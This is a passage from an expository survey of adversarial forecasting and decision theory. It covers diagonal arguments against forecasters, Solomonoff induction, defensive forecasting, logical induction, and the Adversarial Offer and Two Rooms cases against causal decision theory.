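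The constructions also let each outcome depend on the forecast, but the same sequences can come from a process that does not react to forecasts, such as the weather. If a deterministic forecaster uses only past outcomes, anyone can run it in advance and write down the whole sequence that defeats it. That sequence is then fixed, and something unrelated to the forecaster could produce it. Under Dawid's rule, for example, an endless run of dry days defeats a forecaster who always announces 1/2, and deserts have long dry runs. It would take a remarkable coincidence, however, for the weather to keep defeating a complicated forecaster. If the forecaster also uses satellite pictures, an adversary needs those pictures to compute its forecasts.

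Finally, the adversary needs enough computing resources to rerun the forecaster, unless there is a shortcut to the forecast. An adversary who starts without a record of the earlier rounds also has to run all of them. If the forecaster uses *t*² steps in round *t*, the first 50 rounds take about 43,000 steps, compared with 2,500 for round 50 alone.

This gives the forecaster a partial defence. If programs are limited to a fixed number of steps per round, a forecaster that uses well over that number can learn every pattern they can generate, for instance by going through a list of the programs and following the first that fits the record. Some sequence still defeats this forecaster, but generating it takes more computation than the limit allows. This explains why limiting the speed of hypotheses or traders can make a standard attainable. The defence doesn't work for Putnam's universal learning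 machine, which had to learn every computable pattern, however slow to generate.

### Whether such sequences are rare

The statistician Mark Schervish argued in 1985 that forecasters can't dismiss these sequences as rare. According to Belot, he proved that every forecaster fails to be calibrated on uncountably many sequences, too many to put in even an infinite numbered list. There are also uncountably many sequences on which all computable forecasters fail at once. Schervish concluded that failing to be calibrated is as normal as succeeding.

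Belot finds a reply in Dawid's *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985). An uncountable set can still be sparse in the sense of having probability zero, and every computable Bayesian forecaster assigns probability zero to the set of sequences on which all computable forecasters fail.

Belot rejects this reply and uses a topological measure of size instead. He imagines two players who build a sequence together, each adding a finite string of outcomes in turn. The first player wants the forecaster to be calibrated on the finished sequence. The second player follows Dawid's rule until the average discrepancy, over either the forecasts below 1/2 or the rest, exceeds 1/4 in absolute value. Suppose the forecaster has made 1,000 forecasts, all of at least 1/2, with an average discrepancy of zero. If its forecasts stay in that range, the second player needs at most 1,001 more days to push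 the average past that threshold. The second player can do this on every turn, so the average never settles at zero, whatever the first player does.

Topologists call a set of sequences meagre when the second player can always keep the finished sequence out of it, and they treat meagre sets as rare. The sequences on which a given forecaster is calibrated form a meagre set. Since there are only countably many computable forecasters, a typical sequence defeats all of them.

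The two measures disagree about a fair coin. A forecaster who always announces 1/2 is calibrated, in Belot's weakest sense, exactly when the proportion of ones approaches 1/2. A fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 1, but the set of these sequences is meagre. So neither measure determines how likely a forecaster is to meet a bad sequence, because that depends on where the outcomes come from. Someone forecasting a fair coin can safely ignore bad sequences, but an opponent who runs a copy of the forecaster is certain to produce one, however rare they are by either measure.

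Belot concludes, more narrowly, that Bayesian theories of rationality require forecasters to be certain of being calibrated, even when they know they fail on typical sequences. He adds that this need not trouble a practical statistician, for whom long-run calibration is a remote concern.

### Sterkenburg on universal learning machines

Putnam also claimed that another method could do what Carnap's could not. A scientist keeps a list of the hypotheses proposed so far and predicts with the first one that fits all the data. If the true pattern is computable and someone proposes it, the scientist will eventually accept it and keep it. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour, considers this claim the weak spot in Putnam's case against Carnap. The method depends on an outside supply of hypotheses, which no program can generate if it includes every computable pattern.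 A Bayesian forecaster with access to the same supply would learn just as much, so the diagonal argument gives no reason to prefer the scientist's method to Carnap's.

A natural way to build a universal forecaster is to combine all the computable ones. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, distinguishes two reasons for doing this. One is to learn whatever pattern the world produces, and the other is to predict about as well as any forecaster that people could program. The first assumes that the world produces only computable patterns, though Schervish had joked that nature need not share statisticians' limits.

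The combined forecaster, or mixture, gives each computable forecaster *i* a positive weight *w*(*i*), with the weights adding up to at most 1. It forecasts a weighted average of their probabilities and shifts weight towards those that gave the actual outcomes higher probabilities. A forecaster's loss on each outcome is −log<sub>2</sub> *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave that outcome. A forecast of 1/2 therefore has a loss of 1, and a correct forecast made with certainty has a loss of 0. On every sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of forecaster *i* by at most −log<sub>2</sub> *w*(*i*), because the mixture gives the whole sequence a probability at least *w*(*i*) times as high as forecaster *i* does. If *w*(*i*) is 1/1,024, the extra loss is at most 10, however long the sequence.

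The mixture seems to meet Putnam's first condition, but it cannot meet the second, because no program can compute it. Suppose one could. Putnam's four steps would then generate a computable sequence on which the mixture has a loss of at least 1 in every round. Some forecaster in the pool predicts that sequence perfectly and has no loss. If that forecaster's starting weight is 1/1,024, the mixture's total loss can be at most 10, but after 11 rounds it is at least 11. With a smaller weight, the contradiction takes more rounds.

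Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s and Leonid Levin in 1970 avoided this problem by relaxing the second condition. Their forecaster assigns a probability to every finite string of bits. A program can compute better and better lower bounds on each probability, but may never determine how close they are to it. The class of forecasters that meet this weaker condition contains a universal member, which learns every computable sequence.

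The difficulty returns when the forecaster has to make a forecast. The probability that the next bit is 0 is a ratio, the probability of the longer string divided by that of the record so far. Improving the lower bounds can push a ratio up or down. Sterkenburg uses a version of Putnam's original argument to prove that no program can approach all these forecasts from below. Suppose one could. An adversary could then proceed as follows:

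1. Supply zeros until the program's lower bound for another 0 passes 1/2. This must happen eventually, because the forecaster learns every computable sequence, including one that ends in endless zeros.
2. Supply a 1 instead.
3. Return to zeros until the bound passes 1/2 again, supply another 1, and continue in this way.

The resulting sequence is computable, but the forecaster gives less than 1/2 to the actual outcome every time a 1 occurs. This contradicts the assumption that it learns every computable sequence. The diagonal argument still works if we relax the condition again and require only that a program's successive estimates eventually settle on the right forecast. For any such forecaster, the argument produces a sequence of the same kind that the forecaster never learns. Sterkenburg shows that the same happens at every further level of the standard hierarchy of computability, and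 concludes that "Putnam's argument stands".

Some defenders of Solomonoff's approach suggest using a computable approximation in practice. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) objects that Putnam's argument applies directly to any such approximation. The approximation is a computable forecaster, so the original four steps generate a computable sequence that it never learns.

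## Forecasts that no continuous betting strategy can beat

Under Dawid's rule, it rains after any forecast below 1/2 and stays dry after any other, so a bettor who wants to profit from every round must switch from buying to selling at exactly 1/2. If the bettor's stake instead varies continuously with the forecast, the forecaster can always find a forecast at which the bettor gains nothing, whatever the outcome.

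### The balancing price

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer proved this for sequences of bits in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005). Each round of their game has four steps:

1. The bettor announces a continuous function *S*, where *S*(*p*) is the number of tickets the bettor will buy (or sell, if negative) at price *p*.
2. The forecaster announces a price *p* between 0 and 1.
3. The environment, which has seen both moves, chooses the bit *y*.
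4. The bettor's capital changes by *S*(*p*)(*y* − *p*).

The theorem is that the forecaster can play so that the bettor's capital never rises. The proof uses the intermediate value theorem, by which a continuous function that is positive at one point and negative at another must be zero somewhere between them. This leaves only three cases:

- If *S*(*p*) = 0 at some price, the forecaster announces that price and the bettor does not trade.
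- If *S* is positive everywhere, the forecaster announces 1. The bettor then pays 1 for each ticket, which is the most it can return.
- If *S* is negative everywhere, the forecaster announces 0, and the bettor gives tickets away.

A bettor with the stake *S*(*p*) = 0.6 − *p* buys a tenth of a ticket at a price of 0.5 and gains 0.05 if the bit is 1. At 0.7 the bettor sells a tenth of a ticket and gains 0.07 if the bit is 0. An environment that sees the price before choosing the bit can make the bettor gain at any price except 0.6, where the stake is zero. The forecaster therefore announces 0.6. This need not be the true chance of a 1, and the forecaster can find it without any information about the environment.

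The forecaster needs the bettor's function, which it can compute by running the bettor's program. It can then find the balancing price by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. The stake at 0.5 is positive, so the search moves to the upper half. The stake at 0.75 is negative, so the next price to try is 0.625. After ten halvings, the remaining interval is less than a thousandth wide. A small error in the price does little harm, because the bettor stakes very little near the balancing price.

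### From one bettor to a pool

A forecaster can defeat the bettors it faces and still forecast badly. Suppose the pool contains only two bettors. One grows rich if the bits exceed the forecasts on average, and the other if they fall short. Vovk and colleagues show that, in the limit of small stakes, the forecaster can defeat both with a crude rule. It announces 1 if the past bits add up to more than the past forecasts, 0 if they add up to less, and either one in a tie. If the bits run 1, 0, 1, 0 and the forecaster settles ties by announcing 0, its forecasts are 0, 1, 0, 1. Neither bettor grows rich because the errors cancel, even though every forecast is completely wrong.

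A richer pool rules this out. The sum of several continuous stake functions is also continuous, so the forecaster can treat a whole pool as a single bettor and find one price that balances their combined trades. Some bettors can specialize in forecasts near a particular value. For example, let *w*(*p*) be a weight that is 1 at a price of 0.7 and falls continuously to 0 at 0.69 and 0.71. One bettor stakes a fraction ε*w*(*p*) of its capital on a 1, where ε is a small constant, and another stakes the same fraction on a 0. If the first bettor's capital never grows to more than *C* times its starting value, then

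Σ *w*(*p*<sub>t</sub>)(*y*<sub>t</sub> − *p*<sub>t</sub>) / Σ *w*(*p*<sub>t</sub>) ≤ ln *C* / (ε Σ *w*(*p*<sub>t</sub>)) + ε.

The left side is the average discrepancy on days with a forecast near 0.7. Suppose 100 such bettors, covering different forecast values, split a starting capital of 1 equally. The forecaster keeps their total capital from rising above 1, and none of them can fall below zero, so no bettor can multiply its share by more than 100. With ε = 0.05 and weights that add up to 10,000, the average discrepancy is at most about 0.06. The bettor who takes the opposite side gives the same limit in the other direction. A smaller ε gives a tighter limit but needs more days.

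This is a form of calibration, and it holds for every sequence, including one that an adversary constructs. But a weather forecaster can be calibrated while ignoring satellite pictures that would make its forecasts much more informative, so Vovk and colleagues also let the bettors' stakes depend on such side information.

Letting the stakes shrink towards zero gives a simpler method, which they call K29. Its pooled stake at price *p* is

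*S*(*p*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> exp(−(*p* − *p*<sub>i</sub>)²/4σ²) (*y*<sub>i</sub> − *p*<sub>i</sub>),

where the sum runs over past rounds and σ sets how close two forecasts must be to count as similar. The pool buys at a price if bits have tended to exceed similar forecasts in the past. With σ = 0.01, K29 and Laplace's rule gave almost the same forecasts on 1,000 random bits. The researchers then added 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. K29 moved down fairly quickly during the zeros, whereas Laplace's rule, which counts all past bits equally, would still be at about 0.25 when the zeros ended. When the ones began, K29 rose but hesitated around 0.5, its level during the random bits. This was one demonstration on artificial data, so it illustrates how the method behaves and says little about its accuracy elsewhere.

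### How Dawid's bettor escapes the theorem

A bettor gains at least 1/2 in every round of Dawid's sequence by buying one ticket when the price is below 1/2 and selling one otherwise. The bettor's stake jumps from 1 to −1 at a price of 1/2, so the forecaster cannot announce a price that makes the stake zero.

Suppose we replace the jump with a gradual change, so that the bettor buys one ticket at prices up to 0.49, sells one at 0.51 or above, and changes its stake steadily in between, reaching zero at 0.5. If the forecaster announced exactly 0.5 every day, Dawid's rule would produce only zeros, and a bettor that always sells near 0.5 would keep making money. Its growing stake would push the balancing price slightly below 0.5, where the rule produces a 1. With a sufficiently fine pool of continuous bettors, the forecasts approach 0.5 and fall on both sides of it.

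Someone who can read every digit of these forecasts will still find that each one was on the wrong side of 1/2. Vovk and colleagues accept this, but reply that no one who reads forecasts with finite precision can detect the failure. This weakens calibration, because it gives up tests that separate forecasts below 1/2 from the rest. They add that the stronger kind of calibration seems to require randomization, though a little is enough.

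*Predictions as statements and decisions* traces the idea behind the 2005 paper's theorem to an earlier lemma of Levin's, which produces ideal forecasts for a given test of randomness, and credits Takemura with the first version for betting games, in 2004. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the result to forecasts with many components.

The theorem does not require full continuity. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) allows a bettor's payoff to jump as the forecast changes, provided that the payoff at the jump is no higher than the payoffs approached from either side. Dawid's bettor breaks this condition. If the bit is 0, the bettor loses nearly 1/2 when the forecast is just below 1/2 but gains 1/2 when it is exactly 1/2. To meet the condition, the bettor would have to lose at 1/2 whichever bit came up, and the forecaster could then announce 1/2.

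### Markets in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues apply the same idea to all the sentences of a formal language at once. Each day, a reasoner announces a price for a share in each sentence. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true and nothing otherwise. New facts come from a deductive process, a program that adds to a list of proved sentences each day. On day *n*, for example, it might list every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) with a proof of at most *n* characters.

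A trader is a program that takes the day number n and outputs a trading strategy in time polynomial in n. The strategy is a formula that sets how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given all prices up to and including that day's. It can add and multiply prices, take the larger of two quantities and use a safe form of division, all of which keep it continuous. For example, a strategy might buy the cheaper of a sentence and its double negation and sell the more expensive one, in proportion to the gap between their prices. Garrabrant and colleagues note that requiring continuity amounts to giving traders only finite-precision access to the prices.

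Calculating a trader's gains is harder than with coin tosses, because many sentences stay unsettled for a long time, and some are never settled. The definition therefore uses worlds, each of which assigns true or false to every sentence. A world is plausible on day *n* if it makes every sentence on that day's list true and follows the rules for words such as "not", "and" and "or". A plausible world may still contain a contradiction that nobody has found yet.

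Suppose a trader buys ten shares of sentence A at 20 cents and ten of sentence B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If both sentences are false, the trader loses $5. If one is true, it gains $5, and if both are true, it gains $15. When the deductive process proves "A or B", the worlds where both are false stop being plausible. The trader is now at least $5 ahead in every plausible world, even if neither A nor B can ever be proved separately.

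A trader exploits the market if its worth, across all days and plausible worlds, is bounded below but not above. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and the proof arrives on day 20. A trader that buys one share a day has at most $9.50 at risk before the proof. From then on, each share is certainly worth $1, so the trader's worth grows by 50 cents a day. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a reasoner that meets it is called a logical inductor.

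Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general, and each run takes far longer than the last. Under this criterion, a logical inductor learns to price "the output on input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" near $1 by day *n*, long before the run finishes. Otherwise a trader could keep buying these shares below $1, one at a time, and wait for each to pay. If no efficient trader can find a pattern in very remote decimal digits of π, as seems to be the case, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

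The price of any single sentence must also converge. Suppose a price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at each high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. This strategy is discontinuous, but a continuous version also works. The trader holds between zero and one share, buying gradually as the price falls from 45 cents to 40 and selling gradually as it rises from 55 to 60. Each full swing earns at least 10 cents, and the trader never risks more than 45 cents, so it would exploit the market.

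### How the construction works

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm pools all efficient traders and sets prices that limit the pool's profit.

The algorithm first protects the pool from traders that lose without limit. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Each copy trades as the original does, except that the algorithm scales down any trade that could take the copy's losses past its budget in some plausible world. If a copy has a budget of $5, has already lost $3 in some plausible world and could lose another $4 there today, it makes half the trade. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so a copy with a large enough budget trades exactly as the original does.

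The algorithm then adds up the trades of all the copies, giving trader number *k* with a budget of *b* dollars the weight 2<sup>−*k*−*b*</sup>. For example, trader 3 with a budget of $4 has a weight of 1/128. To list the traders, the algorithm goes through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit, and stops any program that exceeds its limit. Only the first *n* traders take part on day *n*, which keeps the calculation finite. The pool can lose at most the weighted sum of all the budgets, which is $2. If any trader exploits the market, the pool does too, because it receives a fixed share of an unlimited gain and loses at most $2 on the rest.

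The last step is to set prices that the pool cannot exploit. Consider the following rule for adjusting the day's prices:

new price = old price + number of shares the pool would buy at the old prices,

with any result below 0 raised to 0 and any result above 1 lowered to 1. Adding a price to a number of shares makes no economic sense, but it moves each price in the right direction. The rule is continuous because the traders are. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which extends the argument for one bit to many prices at once, some set of prices remains unchanged under the rule. At those prices, the pool buys a sentence only at $1 and sells it only at $0, so it can't gain in any world. For a single bettor with the stake 0.6 − *p*, the rule turns every price *p* into *p* + 0.6 − *p* = 0.6, the balancing price from before.

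An exact fixed point may involve prices that no program can write down in full. The algorithm therefore searches through sets of fractional prices until it finds a set at which the pool gains at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars on day *n* in any world. These gains total at most $1 over all days, so the pool does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

### A sentence about its own price

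Logic provides a direct test of the method. A standard technique of Kurt Gödel's lets us write, for each day *n*, a sentence equivalent to "the price of this sentence on day *n* is below 50 cents". If the price that day is 40 cents, the sentence is true and a buyer gains 60 cents, while at 60 cents it is false and a seller gains 60 cents. These sentences have the same structure as Dawid's sequence, with the market as the forecaster.

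The continuity condition excludes a trader that buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 cents or above. Such a trader would leave the market without a stable price. A continuous trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must do neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of these sentences on their own days approach 50 cents. If the prices differed from 50 cents by at least some fixed amount infinitely often, a continuous trader could keep profiting by buying when they were low or selling when they were high.

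The price can't be 50 cents every day, because every sentence would then be false. A trader could sell one share, wait for the deductive process to settle it, and sell the next, gaining 50 cents each time. So the prices must fall slightly below 50 cents often enough to prevent this. If the threshold in the sentences is 80 cents instead, the prices approach 80 cents, and the fraction of sentences that are true keeps returning close to 80 per cent. Once day *n* is over, anyone who computes that day's price to enough digits knows whether the sentence was true, but on the day itself no efficient trader can reliably tell using a continuous strategy.

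A logical inductor therefore doesn't refute Putnam's argument. It never learns to give the correct answer a price well above 50 cents in these cases. It avoids exploitation by keeping its prices so close to 50 cents that no trader in its pool can profit by betting on the correct answer.

### Cost, delay and odd cases

Finding fixed-point prices can take a great deal of computation. Halving works for one bit, but the general algorithm uses brute force. With a grid of 1,000 possible prices for each sentence, ten sentences give 10<sup>30</sup> combinations, and the algorithm must check each one against up to 1,024 assignments of true and false. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They chose it to make the proofs clear, and it shows that a computable solution exists, but not that a fast one does. With a smaller pool of traders,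 the market would have fewer strategies to withstand, but the guarantee would also be weaker.

The guarantee also applies only in the long run. Changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, because traders can make only a finite profit on those days. A logical inductor could price every sentence at $1 for a million days and still meet the criterion.

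No program can calculate in general how long to wait, either. Suppose one could calculate, for each sentence and each margin, a day after which the price must be within that margin of $1 if the sentence is provable. We could then find out whether any sentence is provable by running two searches side by side:

1. Look for a proof.
2. Try ever smaller margins and ever later days, and look for a price that is too low on a day when the price of a provable sentence would have to be within the margin.

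If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price settles below $1, as it does for every unprovable sentence in a logical inductor, and the second search succeeds. Together the two searches would decide provability, which no program can do for theories of this strength. The result applies to every logical inductor, so a better algorithm would not remove the problem. Useful time limits may still exist for narrower classes of sentences.

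A program can also meet the criterion while ignoring the proofs it is shown, because the criterion applies to one deductive process at a time and the program can have that process built in. Such a program would learn nothing from a different process. A natural fix is to require a single procedure to succeed with any deductive process it is given, which the published algorithm already does.

A logical inductor's prices approach $1 for every theorem and $0 for every sentence that can be refuted. A market that used these limiting prices from the first day could be exploited, even though its prices for these sentences would be exactly right. Each day, a trader could buy a share in a false sentence that the deductive process will take a very long time to refute. These shares cost nothing, so the trader risks no money. Until the refutations arrive, some plausible world makes all the remaining shares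 worth $1 each, so the trader's highest plausible worth can grow without limit. This meets the definition of exploitation, although every share will end up worthless.

This happens because the definition counts gains in any world that deduction has not yet excluded. Counting only settled shares would remove the oddity, but it would also leave out the profits of the trader that gains from "A or B" when neither sentence can be settled. The oddity doesn't affect any market that a program could run, since computing the limiting prices would again mean deciding which sentences are provable. But it shows that being exploited in this technical sense can differ from losing money.

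### Why the remedy does not extend to choices

The balancing price protects a forecaster because prices and stakes can both change in small steps. If a price is slightly too low, the forecaster can raise it slightly, and a continuous bettor will buy slightly less. Near the balancing price the stakes are close to zero, so the forecaster loses little from small errors.

An agent's choices usually don't change continuously with its estimates. Suppose an agent takes an option whenever it expects more than 0.5 from it, and otherwise takes a sure 0.5. If its estimate rises from 0.499 to 0.501, it switches from the sure 0.5 to the option. An environment that predicts the choice can then change the whole reward, however small the change in the estimate. The agent can't take slightly less of the option, as a trader can buy a fraction of a share. Its choice jumps like the stake of Dawid's bettor, so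 there may be no estimate that matches the reward it leads to.

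## Choices whose payoff depends on a prediction of the choice

Philosophers have argued about environments that predict an agent's choice since *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) presented a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb. They have mostly argued about how to calculate an option's expected value when choosing the option is itself evidence about its payoff. An agent that follows one popular answer can lose money to anyone who can predict its choices slightly better than chance.

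### Newcomb's problem

A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise. The agent knows all this.

The money is already in place, so an agent who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than one who takes only the opaque box, whatever that box contains. This makes taking both seem right, but almost everyone who takes only the opaque box leaves with $1 million, while almost everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000.

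The two lines of thought correspond to two rules for expected value. Let *k* stand for a possible state of the boxes, and let *u*(*a*, *k*) be the payoff of option *a* in that state. The evidential expected value of *a* is

*V*(*a*) = Σ<sub>k</sub> *P*(*k* | *a*) *u*(*a*, *k*),

where *P*(*k* | *a*) is the probability of the state given that the agent takes *a*. The causal expected value is

*U*(*a*) = Σ<sub>k</sub> *P*(*k*) *u*(*a*, *k*).

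The causal rule uses the plain probability *P*(*k*) because the choice has no influence on the state. In a bet on a coin toss the two rules agree, since the agent learns nothing about how the coin will land from choosing to bet.

Evidential and causal decision theory lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. The evidential value *V* of taking one box is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. The evidential value of taking both is $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $11,000. An agent who follows evidential decision theory maximizes *V*, and so takes one box. An agent who follows causal decision theory maximizes *U*, which depends on how confident the agent already is that the million is there. If that confidence is 30 per cent, taking one box is worth $300,000 and taking both is worth $301,000. The gap is $1,000 at any other starting confidence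 too, so this agent takes both.

The fact that one-boxers end up richer has not settled the matter. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the usual reply that most two-boxers leave with $1,000 because that was all they could get, and they would have left with nothing if they had taken only the opaque box. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) adds that no theory can come out ahead everywhere, because someone could always set up a problem that pays people for using a rival theory. Newcomb's problem also doesn't make a causal agent give money away. The agent expects the opaque box to be empty, so it would pay at most $1,000 to play. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore looked for a case in which a causal agent hands over money it could have kept.

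### The Adversarial Offer

In the Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two closed boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to buy. Her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time, and both sides know it. For now, the buyer has no source of randomness that the seller can't predict.

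Whichever box the buyer takes, there is a 25 per cent chance that the seller failed to predict the choice and the box contains $3. The buyer pays $1 for a box worth 75 cents on average, an average loss of 25 cents. Declining costs nothing, so a buyer who follows the evidential rule declines.

The causal rule recommends buying. Let *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and *p*<sub>0</sub> be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted B1, B2 or neither. B1 is full if she predicted B2 or neither, which has probability *p*<sub>0</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>. B2 is full with probability *p*<sub>0</sub> + *p*<sub>1</sub>. The two probabilities sum to 1 + *p*<sub>0</sub>, so at least one box is full with probability 1/2 or more. The causal value of buying that box is at least 1/2 × $3 − $1, or 50 cents.

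Suppose the buyer assigns probability 0.6 to the seller having predicted B1, 0.3 to B2 and 0.1 to neither. B1 is then full with probability 0.4, and buying it has a causal value of $0.20. B2 is full with probability 0.7, and buying it has a causal value of $1.10, so the buyer chooses B2. But buying B2 is evidence that the seller predicted that choice, so the buyer now thinks B2 is empty with probability 0.75 and wishes they had bought B1. A buyer who understood the game could foresee this, but the causal rule ignores it because buying B2 doesn't cause B2 to be empty.

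The seller can profit with less than 75 per cent accuracy. A causal buyer always takes one of the boxes, so a seller who guesses at random is right half the time. A seller who is right with probability 1/2 + ε can make a profit by replacing the $3 with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At 55 per cent accuracy, for example, she could use $2.10. At least one box then has a causal value of $1.05 or more, which exceeds the $1 price, so the buyer buys. But the box he buys contains 0.45 × $2.10, or 94.5 cents, on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the offer to rock-paper-scissors, in which most people follow patterns that an opponent can exploit. They mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and had reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it lost.

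### Paying to avoid the offer

The buyer loses only on average, because one time in four the box contains $3 and the buyer gains $2. To make the loss certain, the seller might let the buyer return the box straight after the sale for a small fee. But a buyer who knows about the return offer in advance can foresee returning the box and paying the fee, and so may not buy one. *Dutch-Booking CDT* outlines a similar scheme for any decision in which the causal and evidential values differ. The agent makes one bet along with the decision, priced at causal values, and another immediately afterwards, when it has taken its own choice into account.

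Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid the difficulty by putting the extra choice first. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that they can pay her 20 cents to cancel Tuesday's offer. She doesn't try to predict whether the buyer will pay, and the buyer cannot commit on Monday to what they will do on Tuesday.

A causal buyer pays the 20 cents on Monday. The buyer treats Tuesday's choice as an uncertain fact about the future and forecasts it as an outsider would. The buyer expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, which is worse than losing 20 cents on Monday. So the buyer is certain to lose 20 cents, although refusing both offers would have cost nothing.

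This is a Dutch book spread over two days, like the three bets against an agent whose rule for changing its mind is known in advance. In a real Dutch book, the bookmaker knows no more than the agent. The seller can meet this condition if a third party makes the prediction, fills the boxes and hands them over closed. The fault seems to lie in Tuesday's choice, not Monday's, because an agent who used the evidential rule on Monday but knew it would use the causal rule on Tuesday would also pay the 20 cents.

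The case against causal decision theory then runs as follows:

1. A seller can predict some buyers better than chance, and those buyers can know it.
2. The choice has no influence on the contents of the boxes, so causal decision theory values each box by the probability, before the choice, that it is full.
3. A buyer with definite probabilities for the three possible predictions must give at least one box an even chance or better of being full.
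4. So causal decision theory tells the buyer to buy a box, at an average loss of 25 cents.
5. The buyer could have declined and lost nothing, and a correct theory of rational choice would not recommend giving money away like this.

Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the offer is a "devastating counterexample" to causal decision theory in its orthodox form.

### Spencer's Two Rooms

Spencer (2021), in *An argument against causal decision theory*, reaches the same verdict without relying on a loss of money. He starts from The Frustrater, a case that he and Ian Wells introduced. The agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has divided $100 between the boxes so as to frustrate the agent:

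| Prediction | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Payoff of the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $100 | $40 |
| B | $100 | $0 | $40 |
| Envelope | $50 | $50 | $40 |

The payoffs of A and B add up to $100 in every row, so their causal values do too. At least one of them is worth $50 or more, so the causal rule never recommends the envelope. An agent that follows the rule takes a box and usually finds it empty.

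Many people find it obvious that the agent should take the envelope, but defenders of causal decision theory tend to distrust such intuitions, so Spencer supports this one with the Guaranteed Principle. Suppose an agent can choose which of two decisions to face. The first includes an option known to yield a given sum, while every option in the second is known to yield the same smaller sum. The principle says that a rational agent always prefers to face the first. The reasoning is that extra options can't make things worse for someone who will choose well among them.

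Spencer then adds an earlier choice. The agent must enter Room 1, where it gets $35, or Room 2, where it faces The Frustrater. Taking the envelope in Room 2 guarantees $40, so by the principle a rational agent enters Room 2. But an agent that knows it always follows the causal rule knows it will take a box there. It expects to get almost nothing if the predictor is almost perfect, and $26 in a version with a less reliable predictor, so in both cases it prefers the $35 in Room 1. Spencer thinks this is sensible for an agent that knows it will choose badly later. In his view, the mistake is being disposed to take a box, and a rational agent never needs protection from its own dispositions.

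An agent that picks Room 1 is also exploitable, since it ends up with $35 when a different series of choices would certainly have brought $40. Spencer declines to use this as his argument, because he thinks a perfectly rational agent can also pass up a sure gain. His example, which draws on work by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, changes Newcomb's problem. The transparent box contains $10. The opaque box contains $50 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise a debt of $50. After choosing, but before looking, the agent must make one of two bets. It can stake $75 to gain $25 if the prediction was right, or stake $25 to gain $75 if it was wrong. The totals are:

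| Choice and bet | Opaque box contains $50 | Opaque box contains a $50 debt |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only, bet that the prediction was right | $75 | −$125 |
| Opaque box only, bet that it was wrong | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet that it was right | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bet that it was wrong | $135 | −$65 |

If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, any sensible theory will recommend betting that it was right. Suppose a causal agent foresees this bet and at first considers both predictions equally likely. Taking only the opaque box then has a causal value of −$25, the average of $75 and −$125, while taking both has a causal value of −$15. The agent therefore takes both and is certain to lose $15, although another pair of choices would have guaranteed a gain of $25.

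Spencer sees nothing irrational in this. He treats the agent at the two moments as two players in a prisoner's dilemma, each of whom makes the choice that is best in their own judgment, with a result that is bad for both. This defence doesn't apply to Two Rooms. If the agent considers A and B equally likely to contain the $100, then entering Room 2 and taking either box has a causal value of $50 both before and after it enters, so no conflict between the two moments explains why it would accept $35.

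The two papers disagree about what a sure loss proves. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that some of the most influential arguments for maximizing expected value are themselves Dutch book arguments, and that it would be odd to accept such arguments there but reject them elsewhere. Someone who agrees with Spencer about sequences of choices still has to deal with the original offer, which involves only one choice.

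### Replies from causal decision theorists

Some causal theorists deny that the seller could make the prediction. People sometimes outwit predictors, and a buyer with an unpredictable coin could profit from the original offer. But the seller could predict a deterministic program by running a copy of it. Anyone who defends causal decision theory here by denying predictability would therefore have to say that no such program can follow the theory, which Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory.

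Another possible defence, that these cases are outside causal decision theory's scope, is hard to reconcile with the usual argument for the theory. The Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show what causal reasoning gets right. And even if causal decision theory doesn't apply to predictable agents, those agents still need a theory that does.

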